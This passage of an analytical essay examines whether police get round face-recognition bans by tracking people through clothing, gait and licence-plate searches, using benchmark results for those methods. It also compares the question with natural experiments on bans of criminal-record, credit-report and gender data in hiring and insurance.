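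Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, was unusually open about offering Track as a substitute for face recognition. He said the "whole vision" behind it was to find a way to help identify criminals if the company isn't allowed to track people's faces. He added that Track also works when a face is hidden or out of view, which would make it useful even to police who are not subject to a ban.

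A year earlier, Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, had given StateScoop a different account. He said Track arose because police wanted to follow suspects through footage of riots and retail thefts. Users "generally know who they are", he said of the suspects, and are just trying to find them. Both accounts may be true, but they describe different tasks. A coat may work as well as a face for finding a known suspect in thousands of hours of video, but it can't directly give a detective the name of a stranger in a picture.

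Gacek calls Track a "culling tool" for picking out the important parts of videos more quickly, and denies that it is for general surveillance. Nathan Wessler, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) attorney who gave the example of the winter commuter, objects that police might use it to comb through videos they previously had no interest in, a capability no officer had before. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, calls Track "a potentially authoritarian technology" that will help solve some crimes but will also be easy to abuse. Stanley considered the risk especially high in federal agencies, while the government was stepping up its monitoring of immigrants and protesters.

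The two sides largely agree about what the software does but disagree about what police will do once searching becomes easy. The figures that would settle this are missing, such as how many people a department searched for before and after it bought Track. Wessler's prediction is more likely, since people usually do more of something when it becomes easier.

MIT Technology Review could not establish whether anyone was using Track in a place that bans face recognition. Veritone named California, which includes San Francisco and Oakland, among the states where it has clients, but did not identify the departments. Steelberg mentioned several ongoing court cases with evidence from Track but would not name them. Marketplace (2025) went further, presenting state laws on face recognition as the reason some police had turned to Track. That may well be right, but Veritone also sells Track where face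 recognition is legal, so confirming it would require comparing purchases in places with and without a ban.

In May 2025 Track worked only on recorded video, and Steelberg claimed that a live version was less than a year away. More than a year later, Intel's *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows* (2026), a product brief, still described a tool for recorded video. Veritone has advertised Track for "near real-time surveillance" of public gatherings and protests, which could just mean processing footage soon after somebody uploads it. The Intel brief also says that Track "does not perform automated identification or enforcement". Most of these laws depend on the word "identification", whether or not the disclaimer was written with them in mind.

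### Searching by description

Actual use of a rival product is better documented. Flock Safety, best known for cameras that read licence plates, has installed roughly 120,000 cameras across the United States, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. Thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search its data, according to Fortune (2026). Its FreeForm tool lets an officer type a description in ordinary English, and Chemello's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026) reports that it finds people as well as vehicles.

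404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports, from data on the searches, that police had used the cameras to look for people at least hundreds of times, with searches such as "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation, and some covered many hundreds of cameras at once. So police use build and clothing as search terms outside vendor demonstrations. But hundreds of searches is a small number for a network of this size, and many of the officers may also have been free to use face recognition.

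Flock Safety presents the absence of face recognition as a selling point. Its *How AI Video Search Helps Healthcare Security Teams Respond Faster* (2026) offers hospitals searches by details such as clothing "without facial recognition". BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* notes that the company denies its plate-reading system recognises faces or identifies people, but advertises searches for a man in a blue shirt.

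A newer Flock tool, OS Investigate, lets police search for people by how they move around, without a plate number, a name or even a crime. Constantin (2026), in *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement*, summarised WIRED magazine's investigation of the system. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Flock is Secretly Building a Powerful New Prompt-Based AI Tool for Police*, the system can also access police case files, emergency dispatch logs and commercial identity records, so police can use a plate number to find a name, a home address and a list of relatives. They can also search an area drawn on a map for people who fit a physical description.

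This matters more than Track for the question of substitution because it can supply a person's name, which a description of their coat cannot. A driver's car has a registered plate number, and a pattern of journeys can lead to that number. However, WIRED worked largely from the software's code, which shows what the tool can do but not how often police use it. Flock announced platform changes in August 2026 to address privacy concerns and documented abuses by officers, and the ACLU (2026) replied that many of the changes fall short.

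*Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) describes an offer by Vidizmo to run face recognition on footage exported from Flock's cameras. This is face recognition itself, not a proxy for it, so San Francisco's ban would forbid a city department from using it. A city that relies on its camera vendor's promise not to recognise faces has no such protection, since a different vendor can add the feature later.

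### Borrowed searches

Police can also get round a ban by sending a photograph to a department without one and having it run the search. Fortune (2025) reported that some officers do this. The Markup (2021) found police arguing that local bans let them use face recognition results from outside agencies, though Chad Marlow of the ACLU thought they were misreading the bans. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts said that a department may struggle to trace where a tip came from and to make sure that face recognition played no part in it.

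In these cases, police get face recognition results from an agency that the ban does not bind, which is different from substituting a proxy. The remedy is also different, because a legislature can forbid its police to request or receive the results without redefining the technique, and several have done so.

San Francisco forbids departments to solicit results from face recognition, but lets them keep and use results that arrive unrequested if they log them. Oakland's staff must destroy such results immediately, unless the law requires them to keep evidence that helps a defendant, and must report the incident to the city's privacy commission. Anyone whose information the city obtained in violation of the ordinance can sue for at least $1,000. Maine bars agreements with third parties, makes unlawfully obtained results inadmissible as evidence, and generally requires officials to delete them.

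The Marshall Project (2025) reported that Milwaukee police were considering sharing 2.5 million jail booking photographs with a software company in exchange for face recognition search licences worth $24,000. City officials said they would use the technology only in ongoing investigations and not to establish probable cause. This payment in kind would get around a ban only if the ban restricted spending on face recognition but not its use.

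Virginia and New Orleans both reversed their bans, according to Fortune. Repeals and borrowed searches suggest that proxies have not made face bans pointless. If clothing identified people as well as faces do, police would have little reason to ask a neighbouring department for help, and even less to push for a repeal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because police were already borrowing searches in 2021, and Track was still in trials in 2024. Officers who had no good proxy at the time may have one now.

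### The case for a narrow ban

Defenders of face bans have a good reason to treat faces differently, because governments hold enormous collections of faces with names attached. Fortune (2019) cited a 2016 Georgetown Law study finding that police could search the faces of one in two Americans. The FBI's system alone gave access to about 411 million photographs. No comparable register exists for coats or the way people walk. A face is also hard to change. "You simply cannot leave your face at home," ACLU attorney Matt Cagle told ABC7 News for *Oakland bans city use of facial recognition tech*.

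The residual information in a face depends on what police want to know. The face may add very little if they want to know where a person in a red coat went next, as with the commuter at the station, but it may add nearly everything if they want to know who the person is. Picking one person out of 340 million takes about 28 bits. A description that fits one person in a thousand supplies about 10 bits and leaves 340,000 candidates, and police have no register in which to look them up. A face ban can therefore protect a stranger's anonymity fairly well even if it does little to stop police from following them.

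The protection is weaker for drivers, because number plates do have a register. It also weakens the longer police follow an unnamed person, because they will probably see the person arrive at a home or workplace eventually, and can then find out who lives or works there.

A narrow ban may also be the only kind that passes. Kenneth Bogner, who sponsored Montana's bill, told the Missoula Current that it "cuts out the form of the technology most likely to be abused" and keeps the uses that help. Maine's statute came out of negotiations that included the State Police, and both chambers passed it unanimously, according to the ACLU of Maine, which called it the strongest statewide law of its kind in the country. Oakland's council also voted unanimously, for a much broader ban, but such a ban is easier to pass in a liberal city council than in a state legislature, and the police had less to lose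 because they were not using the banned techniques.

A city can also ban one technique and review the others. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* includes a statement from supporters praising both the ban and the new oversight process. Berkeley also has both, since Berkeley City Council's *Ordinance No. 7,676-N.S* (2019) added a face ban to the city's existing surveillance rules. When police technology came before the council in March 2026, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) raised concerns about Flock as a vendor and about "cumulative surveillance architecture". A face ban alone would not have given the board an occasion to discuss Flock's cameras.

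The San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance* exempts cameras that the police chief approves from the city's usual surveillance review. New software that analyses the footage might still need review, but the cameras would already be in place.

The available records cannot show that face searches fell after a ban, a finding that would help the bans' defenders. San Francisco's police and district attorney both said that they did not use face recognition when the ban passed, according to The Register (2019), and Oakland's police had not obtained any software either, so the number of searches these agencies ran themselves could hardly fall. Any benefit would lie in searches they never began as face recognition spread elsewhere, and measuring that would require comparable cities without a ban.

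Such a comparison would be difficult, because most departments do not have to report their use of face recognition and few keep records of it, according to Fortune's 2025 article. Maine is an exception, since its State Police and Bureau of Motor Vehicles must log every request for a face search. Versions of the logs that do not identify the person under investigation are public records. They list the date, the requesting official's name and department, the databases searched, the suspected offence, and the race and sex of the person under investigation. The logs could show whether requests rise or fall from now on, but they began with the statute and have no earlier figures.

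## Laboratory tests of identifying people without their faces

Computer vision researchers use benchmarks, shared collections of images or video of known people, to measure how well clothing and gait can replace the face. On these tests, clothing works very well until the person changes it. Gait seems to work better than clothing after such a change, but it is much less reliable on unfamiliar cameras.

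### From video to a vector

A gait system finds a person in each frame of a video, tracks them from frame to frame and cuts them out of the background. Most systems then keep only a silhouette, a white shape on black that is often just 64 pixels high. A neural network converts the sequence of silhouettes into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Training adjusts the network until two walks by the same person give similar vectors and walks by different people give dissimilar ones. The network can then produce vectors for people who were not in its training data.

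A re-identification system works similarly but usually starts from single colour images, so its vectors can also reflect clothing and belongings, such as a red coat or a striped bag. Both kinds of system search by comparing the vector for the person being sought, called the query, with every vector in a gallery of earlier sightings. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. For example, with vectors of only two numbers, a query at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 with (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 with (1, 0), so the system would rank (0.6, 0.8) higher.

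Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the top-ranked result is the right person. Most of these tests are closed-set, meaning the right person is always in the gallery, so the system never has to detect that someone is absent.

### Scores for gait and clothing

*DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares gait methods on Gait3D and GREW, two large datasets from outside the laboratory. *Thinking Before Matching* (2026) gives results on Market-1501, a standard re-identification dataset of people in unchanged clothes. *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) and *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* (2026) use PRCC and LTCC, two smaller datasets that show people in different outfits.

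| Dataset | People | Test conditions | Rank-1 accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait3D | 4,000 | Gait, 39 surveillance cameras | 85.6% | Lin and colleagues |
| GREW | About 26,000 | Gait, unstaged video from many cameras | 85.8% | Lin and colleagues |
| Market-1501 | 1,501 | Same clothes, 6 campus cameras | 96.5% | *Thinking Before Matching* |
| PRCC | 221 | Same clothes, 3 cameras | 100% | Nir and colleagues |
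| PRCC | 221 | Changed clothes, 3 cameras | 74.5% | Nir and colleagues |
| LTCC | 152 | Same clothes, at least 2 cameras per person | 89.2% | *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* |
| LTCC | 152 | Changed clothes, at least 2 cameras per person | 60.9% | Nir and colleagues |

Each dataset's number of people includes those whose images the researchers used for training, so each search covers fewer people. Market-1501 is also one of the easier datasets. According to *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026), its images are relatively sharp, whereas those in MSMT17, which has 4,101 people and 15 cameras, vary much more in quality and weather. The system that scored 96.5% on Market-1501 scored 86.8% on MSMT17.

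Testing the same model with and without clothing changes gives the clearest measure of how much clothing contributes to identification. When people changed clothes, the rank-1 accuracy of the model in *Two-Stage Prompt Learning* fell from 100% to 68.0% on PRCC and from 89.2% to 53.6% on LTCC. Rank-1 accuracy understates the loss for anyone trying to follow a person, because it only requires the top match to be correct. Mean average precision, which measures how well a system ranks all the correct sightings above the wrong ones, fell from 75.4% to 27.2% on LTCC.

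The highest LTCC score may be slightly inflated because Nir and colleagues built on the code of an earlier system, DIFFER. In *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification*, Kim and Kim (2026) point out that DIFFER started from a baseline of 54.6%, while others with identical settings started from about 45%. Kim and Kim's own system scored 56.1% on LTCC and 74.4% on PRCC.

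Scores after a change of clothes also do not measure what a system could do without faces, because the images show whole people. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) lists facial structure among the cues that such systems use when clothing does not help. A competition with overhead cameras, which Nir and colleagues also entered, is a better test of following people without faces. Faces were not visible, and people kept the same clothes. The team's system reached 99.8%, and 97.2% with depth images, which record distance instead of colour.

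Dominguez-Dager and colleagues also tested identification over time, using footage of 22 people recorded by seven office cameras over seven months. An existing system, SapiensID, had a rank-1 accuracy of 61–66% within a session, but only 36–43% across different days, when people had changed clothes. The researchers then had a general-purpose image-and-text model re-examine a shortlist of candidates, which raised accuracy to 76–77% within a session and 47–57% across days. These scores are still poor for a group of 22 people whose faces the cameras could often see.

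### What gait systems recognise

The silhouettes used in gait recognition show a person's build and the outline of their coat as well as their movement. Lin and colleagues' comparison includes methods that use only a skeleton, the positions of the joints. On Gait3D, the best skeleton method scored 38.1%, against 74.4% for the best silhouette method. On GREW, the scores were 77.4% and 77.7%. How much these systems depend on body shape therefore varies by dataset. A law that banned recognising people by "the way they walk" might leave room to argue about whether it covers much of the information a gait system uses.

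On SUSTech1K, a dataset of 1,050 people filmed outdoors, a method called DPGait scored 90.3% for normal walking and 64.3% after a change of clothes. It did best among the compared methods that used only one kind of input, though some that combined several did better overall. On CCPG, a dataset of 200 people, DPGait scored 88.6% when people changed their clothes completely and 88.8% when they wore uniforms, which would prevent a search by clothing from telling them apart.

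*Gait Recognition via Collaborating Discriminative and Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) found that methods that recognize people's gait from their silhouettes scored at most 27.3% in low light, because the outlines were so poor. DPGait scored 63.1% at night.

The most serious weakness is that performance drops when the cameras change. Lin and colleagues' own system scored 85.6% on SUSTech1K after training on that dataset, but 47.3% after training on Gait3D. On Gait3D, its score fell from 81.6% to 28.8% when it was trained on CCPG instead. A police department that bought a ready-trained gait system would be closer to the case where the training and test data come from different datasets, unless the vendor retrained the system on footage from the department's own cameras.

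### Five attributes in a crowd

A search by description needs no vector that an officer could not put into words. Suppose a witness describes someone in dark trousers, a padded coat, boots and a woollen hat, carrying a backpack. Among passers-by, 50% wear dark trousers, 10% a padded coat, 10% boots and 5% a woollen hat, and 4% carry a backpack. If these attributes are independent, the share of people who have all five is

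0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.00001

Among 10,000 people, five facts about a person, none of them rare, would match an expected 0.1 other people by chance. Five such facts are therefore usually enough to single out one person, although about one search in ten would also match at least one other person.

But people do not choose each item of clothing independently. On a cold day, perhaps half of those in padded coats wear boots, instead of 10%, and perhaps 30% of those wearing both also wear a woollen hat, instead of 5%. If the trousers and backpack remain independent of the rest, the expected number of chance matches rises to 3, even though each item is as common overall as before.

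| How the attributes go together | Expected chance matches among 10,000 people |
|---|---|
| All five independent | 0.1 |
| Half of those in padded coats wear boots | 0.5 |
| In addition, 30% of those with coat and boots wear the hat | 3 |
| 1% of passers-by wear a courier's uniform with all five items | About 100 |
| Everyone with the backpack has the other four items | 400 |

The last figure is the maximum, because only 4% of people carry the backpack. The same description is 4,000 times less useful when the traits overlap completely than when they are independent.

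The software may also miss the hat or mistake dark trousers for a skirt in a blurred image, so an officer might accept anyone who matches at least four of the five attributes. Even if the attributes are independent, this raises the expected number of chance matches from 0.1 to 6.3.

Knowing when and where a person was last seen makes them much easier to identify. If only 300 people could have walked from one camera to the next in the time available, the winter figure of 3 falls to 0.09. *Separating Protocol Effects from Spatio-Temporal Evidence in Person Re-Identification Re-Ranking* (2026) notes that appearance remains ambiguous across cameras even with better networks, which is a reason to combine it with evidence about time and place.

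### The face as a yardstick

Face recognition is a variable standard of comparison because its accuracy depends on the lens. In *GaitFace*, Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026) filmed 70 volunteers from up to 100 metres away, in two sessions several weeks apart, and compared the footage with videos of the same people's faces from a phone's front camera. With a zoom lens at 100 metres, the best face model wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of genuine matches, at a threshold set to accept about 1% of false ones. Without the zoom, a face was about 18 by 22 pixels. From the ground floor, the best models wrongly rejected about 20% of genuine matches, even after combining 40 frames. From the third floor, all four models did little better than chance.

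Pretrained gait models did badly on the same volunteers. All averaged below 30% rank-1 accuracy from both camera positions, though a random guess would be right only 1.4% of the time. The volunteers' different jackets made a fairly small difference, lowering one model's accuracy from 26.8% to 24.0%, for instance.

The 1% error rate for faces and the 30% accuracy for gait don't show how many times better one method is than the other, because they measure different tasks. In the face test, the system had to decide whether two samples came from the same person, which is equally hard whatever the size of the database, whereas the gait figure is rank-1 accuracy, which depends on how many people are in the database. A face system that wrongly matches 0.1% of strangers would produce an average of 0.07 false matches in a search of 70 strangers, but 1,000 in a search of a million. Komaty and colleagues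 also made the gait test harder by comparing only walks in different directions.

A fairer comparison tests both signals on the same clips with the same measure. Footage from the Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range programme (BRIAR), funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm IARPA, makes this possible. In *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, Liu, Chimitt and colleagues (2025) tested a system called FarSight on BRIAR footage taken from long distances or steep angles, including from drones. Some cameras were as far as 1,000 metres away. The test covered 424 people, mixed with 675 others included only to make the search harder.

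FarSight produces separate vectors for face, gait and body shape, scores each against the gallery, and combines the scores, giving less weight to the face when the image is poor. Liu and colleagues measured how often the right person was among the top 20 results. They also ran an open search, in which the person might not be in the gallery. They set the threshold so that 1% of searches for absent people raised a false alarm, then counted the people in the gallery that the system missed.

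| Signal | In top 20, face unusable | In top 20, face visible | Missed in open search, face unusable | Missed in open search, face visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 42.9% | 80.0% | 82.5% | 57.1% |
| Gait | 90.6% | 93.2% | 78.3% | 75.9% |
| Body shape | 79.1% | 82.9% | 86.6% | 83.1% |
| All three | 91.0% | 95.5% | 69.3% | 44.9% |

Gait was better than the face at producing a shortlist, even when the face was visible. In an open search the face did better, and gait missed three-quarters of the people it should have found. This is probably because a person's walk differs from most other people's but closely resembles a few, so the system cannot reliably make the final choice. Gait could still be very useful to investigators with time to check 20 candidates, but an automatic alarm at a railway station could not rely on it.

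The comparison omits gait plus body shape without the face, the combination most relevant to a face ban. When the face was unusable, combining all three signals barely improved on gait alone for the shortlist, so the missing figure is probably close to 90%. FarSight's gait model had an advantage over those in the *GaitFace* test because its training data included other footage from the BRIAR programme.

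Face recognition also often misses people under these conditions. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran its own open search on BRIAR footage, with one frontal photograph per person, FarSight missed 32% of the people it should have found, and two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%.

### Following a person and naming one

These measurements support a distinction between following a person and naming them. Police can use clothing to follow someone for hours, or for days if the person keeps wearing the same clothes. Gait may let them recognise the person again after a change of clothes, but the evidence covers weeks or months at most, and tests in which volunteers change jackets do not measure the effects of ageing, weight gain or a knee injury.

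Following someone over a long route is harder than it looks from the scores, because errors add up. If each link from one camera to the next is right 96.5% of the time, and the errors are independent, a trail of 20 links is entirely correct only 49% of the time. An officer who checks each link by eye can do better, which is how Veritone Track is meant to work.

Clothing or gait can identify a person by name only if a database links it to that name. A match in Market-1501 leads to another picture of the same pedestrian, whose "identity" in the dataset is a number. Komaty and colleagues faced this problem when they designed their border-crossing test. Travellers can register their faces at home with a phone, but the researchers considered it unfeasible for them to record their walk in high quality, so the gait gallery had to come from surveillance footage.

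This limit depends on what governments choose to collect. BRIAR enrolled its volunteers by filming them indoors from several angles, and a jail could film people walking as easily as it photographs them. Governments could then name people from their gait, at least those who had been arrested. They could not do this with clothing, because a record of what people wear would soon be out of date.

### Larger crowds and missing groups

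Even GREW's 26,000 people are far fewer than the population of a large city. Suppose each stranger in a gallery independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resembling the query more closely than the right person does. The right person would then come first 90% of the time among 100 strangers, 37% among 1,000, and almost never among 10,000. Real accuracy falls more slowly because some people are distinctive and stay easy to find, but a score from a few hundred people is weak evidence of accuracy in a city of millions.

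Average scores can also hide differences between groups. A system that is right 85% of the time overall may be much worse for women, older people or wheelchair users, and police may stop the people it misidentifies. The datasets are often too small or too uneven to reveal these differences. Komaty and colleagues recorded their volunteers' age, gender and skin colour so that others could test for them, but most of the volunteers had lighter skin. A long-range gait dataset in *Walking Further* (2026) has 79 men and 22 women. If a system recognised 80% of those 22 women, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way.

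## Natural experiments: bans on criminal-record, credit and gender data

When a law hides an applicant's criminal record, an employer may work it out from other information, and the ban then achieves little. An employer who cannot do that may guess from a cruder trait such as race, which harms applicants who share the trait but have no record. Economists call this statistical discrimination, because the employer judges a person by the average of a group.

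Guessing criminal records from race recovers very little of the banned information. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016) cites an estimate that 25% of Black Americans have a felony conviction, compared with 6% of everyone else. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs, 200 of them Black, and that these rates hold. Then 50 Black applicants and 48 others have convictions. An employer who rejected every Black applicant would turn away 150 people without a conviction and let through almost half of those who have one.

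### Comparing places and dates

Economists usually analyse natural experiments of this kind using difference-in-differences. If employment falls from 70% to 66% in cities with a ban and from 70% to 68% in cities without one, they attribute 2 points of the fall to the ban and the other 2 to whatever affected both groups. This works only if employment would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the ban.

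Cities that adopt a ban may already have had different trends from cities that do not. Other laws can also affect the results, as in Seattle, which raised its minimum wage 17 months after it restricted questions about criminal records. National surveys often identify only a respondent's metropolitan area, so researchers may count someone in a suburb as covered by a law that applies only in the city. These surveys also record who has a job, but not who applied for one or why an employer rejected an applicant.

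### Callbacks after "ban the box"

"Ban the box" laws are named after the box on job applications that asks about past convictions. *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination* (2026) estimates that about eighty million Americans, nearly one adult in three, have some criminal record. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) reports that 37 states and 150 cities and counties had such a law by 2021. Most of the laws only delay the question, so employers can still check an applicant's record after an interview or a conditional offer. An employer who uses race to guess whether an applicant has a record can avoid interviewing someone who may fail that check.

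Agan and Starr sent nearly 15,000 fictitious online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after each place adopted its law in 2015. The applicants were pairs of young men, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively white name. They randomly varied whether each applicant had a felony conviction, whether he had been out of work for a year, and whether he had a high school diploma or a GED, an equivalency certificate for people who did not finish school.

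Many employers had never asked about convictions, so the laws did not affect their forms. Agan and Starr therefore measured how much the racial gap in callbacks changed at companies that had to remove the box, and subtracted the change at companies that never had one. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* gives the callback rates at the companies that removed it:

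| | Black applicants | White applicants | White advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 10.7% | 11.5% | 0.8 points, or 7% |
| After the ban | 10.4% | 14.8% | 4.4 points, or 43% |

White applicants with convictions gained the most, and Black applicants with convictions gained much less. Black applicants without convictions lost callbacks, while white applicants without convictions did not.

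If employers had been trying to infer the missing records, they should have paid attention to the GED, because having one predicts a criminal record much better than race does. Yet neither the GED nor the employment gap affected callbacks. In the published version, Agan and Starr conclude that employers were relying on "exaggerated impressions" of racial differences in conviction rates. They also replaced "Statistical Discrimination" in the title with "Racial Discrimination", making it *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*.

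This experiment is the best evidence that a ban led employers to guess criminal records from race, because the researchers controlled everything an employer could see. But it measured callbacks rather than hiring, and half of the fictitious applicants had felony convictions, a far higher share than in the population. Rose (2021) points out in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* that only 37% of the stores had asked about records before the ban. Across all the employers in the experiment, average callback rates rose slightly for both races.

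### A disputed fall in employment

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, looked for the same effect in actual employment, using data from the US government's monthly Current Population Survey from 2004 to 2014. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without college degrees, employment fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%, after a ban. Employment among comparable Hispanic men fell by an estimated 2.3 points, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

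Several details fit the theory that employers were guessing who had a criminal record. The estimated harm to Black men was smaller where they made up more of the population and employers would struggle to fill jobs without them. It was larger when unemployment was high and employers could be choosy. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, became more likely to have jobs.

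Later work casts serious doubt on the estimate. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) corrected errors in the coding of the laws. The CPS estimate stayed about the same, but they could no longer detect any effect on employment in the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample. The difference between the two surveys' estimates was statistically significant. Doleac and Hansen had distrusted the larger survey because it changed its employment question in 2008, but they had still found a significant fall in employment when they used only later years. Burton and Wasser's correction removes much of the support that finding gave to the CPS estimate.

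Kaestner and Wang reproduced the fall in employment for 2004–2014, then extended the data to 2019. For young Black men without degrees, they estimated a rise of two to three points in the later years and a fall of about two points over the whole period, neither statistically significant. A tighter labour market might explain the change, but Kaestner and Wang also found that the early result came mainly from laws covering only state government jobs. These laws appeared to lower employment by 10 points, yet only about 2% of the men in the sample held such jobs, so dismissing all of them would have lowered employment by only about 2 points. The apparent effect also vanished in places with many state workers, where it should have been strongest.

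It is hard to believe that private employers responded so strongly to a law that did not bind them, though some response is possible. Kaestner and Wang call the early result likely spurious, but admit that their own study might miss a small effect. As a placebo test, they also checked whether the bans appeared to change disability rates, which the bans should not affect. Of 45 estimates, 10 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about two. The estimates were not independent, but the result still suggests that studies of this design can produce too many false positives.

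Employers may still be guessing who has a record even if a study finds that a ban had no overall effect on a group's employment. Each group contains people with records, who may gain from a ban, and people without, who may lose, and these effects can cancel out.

### What happened to people with records

Studies that follow people known to have convictions avoid this problem. *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (Craigie, 2020) found that bans raised the probability that people with convictions held a public-sector job by about 30% on average. An earlier version of the study found no evidence of discrimination against young minority men. Governments may comply more fully with their own rules.

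Seattle's 2013 law also covers private employers. Rose linked earnings and court records for about 300,000 people with criminal histories, and compared those in and around Seattle with similar people elsewhere in Washington State. The law had a negligible effect on their employment. Rose suggests that employers postponed their background checks, or that people with records were already applying to companies that did not mind. If employers postponed the checks, they still got the banned information later and did not need a proxy for it.

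Two other studies reached opposite results. Jackson and Zhao found that a Massachusetts law slightly lowered employment among people with records, while Shoag and Veuger found that bans raised employment in high-crime neighbourhoods by around 3.5%. Kaestner and Wang doubt both findings because employment trends in the Massachusetts groups already differed before the law, and because few residents of high-crime neighbourhoods have a record, which makes a 3.5% gain across all residents seem too large.

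In *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied hiring at the University of Texas Medical Branch, which stopped asking about records on its forms and in interviews in 2014 but continued to check them after a conditional offer. They found little or no change in how often people with records received conditional offers, and a small decline for people convicted of drunk driving.

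Offer rates did not necessarily fall most for applicants with the offences the employer had disliked most when it could see records. Weiss and colleagues take this as a sign that managers were not secretly asking about records. They think managers may have relied more on personality traits that correlate with some offences. That would come closer to recovering the banned information than guessing from race would, because a manager assesses each applicant's personality individually. But nobody recorded how managers judged personality, the data did not include race, and the policy applied to the whole employer at once, so there was no control group.

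In *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part III*, law professor Noah Zatz accepts that employers may stereotype after a ban on asking about criminal records, but he blames the stereotyping rather than the ban. He also criticises the opposing argument for ignoring cumulative harm. Zatz answers the question of fault well, but a legislature still has to predict what employers will do. Racial discrimination in hiring is hard to prove, although it is already illegal.

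### What employers wanted instead of credit reports

Ten US states had restricted employers' use of credit reports by 2016. Clifford and Shoag (2016), in *"No More Credit Score"*, used data on 74 million online job advertisements to see what employers asked for instead. After a ban, the share of advertisements that required a college degree rose by about 5 percentage points (22%) in cities with low average credit scores, relative to other cities in the same state and to similar cities in states without a ban. The average experience required rose by about three months (26%).

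A degree may directly help an employer predict who will do the job well, even though it is a poor guide to whether an applicant has missed a credit card payment. In the notation used for residual information, employers were looking for another way to predict the target Y and had no particular interest in recovering the banned signal X, the applicant's credit history.

The ban did help some of its intended beneficiaries. Employment rose by roughly 1.9–3.3% in neighbourhoods with average credit scores below 620, a common cutoff for risky borrowers. In a later version of the paper, Ballance, Clifford and Shoag put the gain at 3.7–7.5%. These neighbourhoods should not have gained if employers had fully recovered the banned information. But employment fell in neighbourhoods with average scores between 630 and 650, where residents probably had good enough credit to pass a credit check but not always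 the degree or experience that employers required instead.

The data cover neighbourhoods, not individuals, so they do not show that the people hired had bad credit. Employer credit checks recorded by Equifax, a credit bureau, fell by only 7–11%, partly because the laws exempt some jobs. *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* compared covered and exempt occupations in the same county and found that vacancies fell by 5.5% in the covered ones, so some employers seem to have responded to the bans by advertising fewer jobs.

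Credit-check bans appear to have hurt Black workers. Clifford and Shoag estimated that Black workers' unemployment rate rose by about 1 percentage point relative to other groups. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that the bans reduced Black job-seekers' job-finding rates by 3 percentage points. Involuntary departures among newly hired Black workers rose by 4 points, which suggests that employers were making worse matches.

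A simple version of Clifford and Shoag's model shows how a ban on credit checks can hurt Black applicants even though their credit scores are lower on average. Suppose an employer hires anyone with an expected quality of at least 50, believes that one group averages 52 and another 48, and gives equal weight to the group average and the credit report. An applicant from the group averaging 48 whose report indicates a quality of 60 has an expected quality of 54 and gets the job. An applicant from the group averaging 52 whose report indicates a quality of 40 has an expected quality of 46 and does not. If a ban removes the report, the employer has only the averages to go on, so it hires everyone from the group averaging 52 and nobody from the other.

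Real employers have other information, and Bartik and Nelson show that its quality matters. A ban harms the group for which the banned signal was most precise compared with the alternatives, whatever the group's average score. The working-paper version of *Deleting a Signal* estimates that interviews and other screening tools are noisier for Black applicants, so a good credit report helped them stand out more. Adding a signal can have the opposite effect to a ban. Doleac and Hansen cite a study by Wozniak in which Black employment rose by 7–30% when employers tested for drugs, apparently because applicants who did not use drugs could prove it.

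### Gender and motor insurance

In *Test-Achats* (March 2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different prices if statistics justified it. The ruling took effect on 21 December 2012. In *Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court had similarly held that an employer's pension plan could not rely on the well-founded prediction that women live longer.

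Young men have more serious car accidents than young women, so motor insurers had a reason to look for proxies for gender. The European Commission's guidance allowed them to use factors that correlate with gender if those are risk factors in their own right. It gave engine size as an example, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars.

Stephen McDonald, an economist at Newcastle University, studied whether British insurers began to use occupation as a proxy for gender. The ban took effect across the EU on one day, so he could not use a member state without the ban for comparison. He instead compared quotes for male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. For young drivers, the male-dominated occupations became relatively more expensive after the ban, and the female-dominated ones cheaper.

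This looks more like recovery of the banned trait than the employers' guesses about race, because occupation does carry information about gender. But the inference is still wrong for many individuals. A young woman who works as a civil engineer may pay more because most of her colleagues are men, while a man who works as a dental nurse gets a discount. An occupation with equal numbers of men and women reveals nothing about a person's gender.

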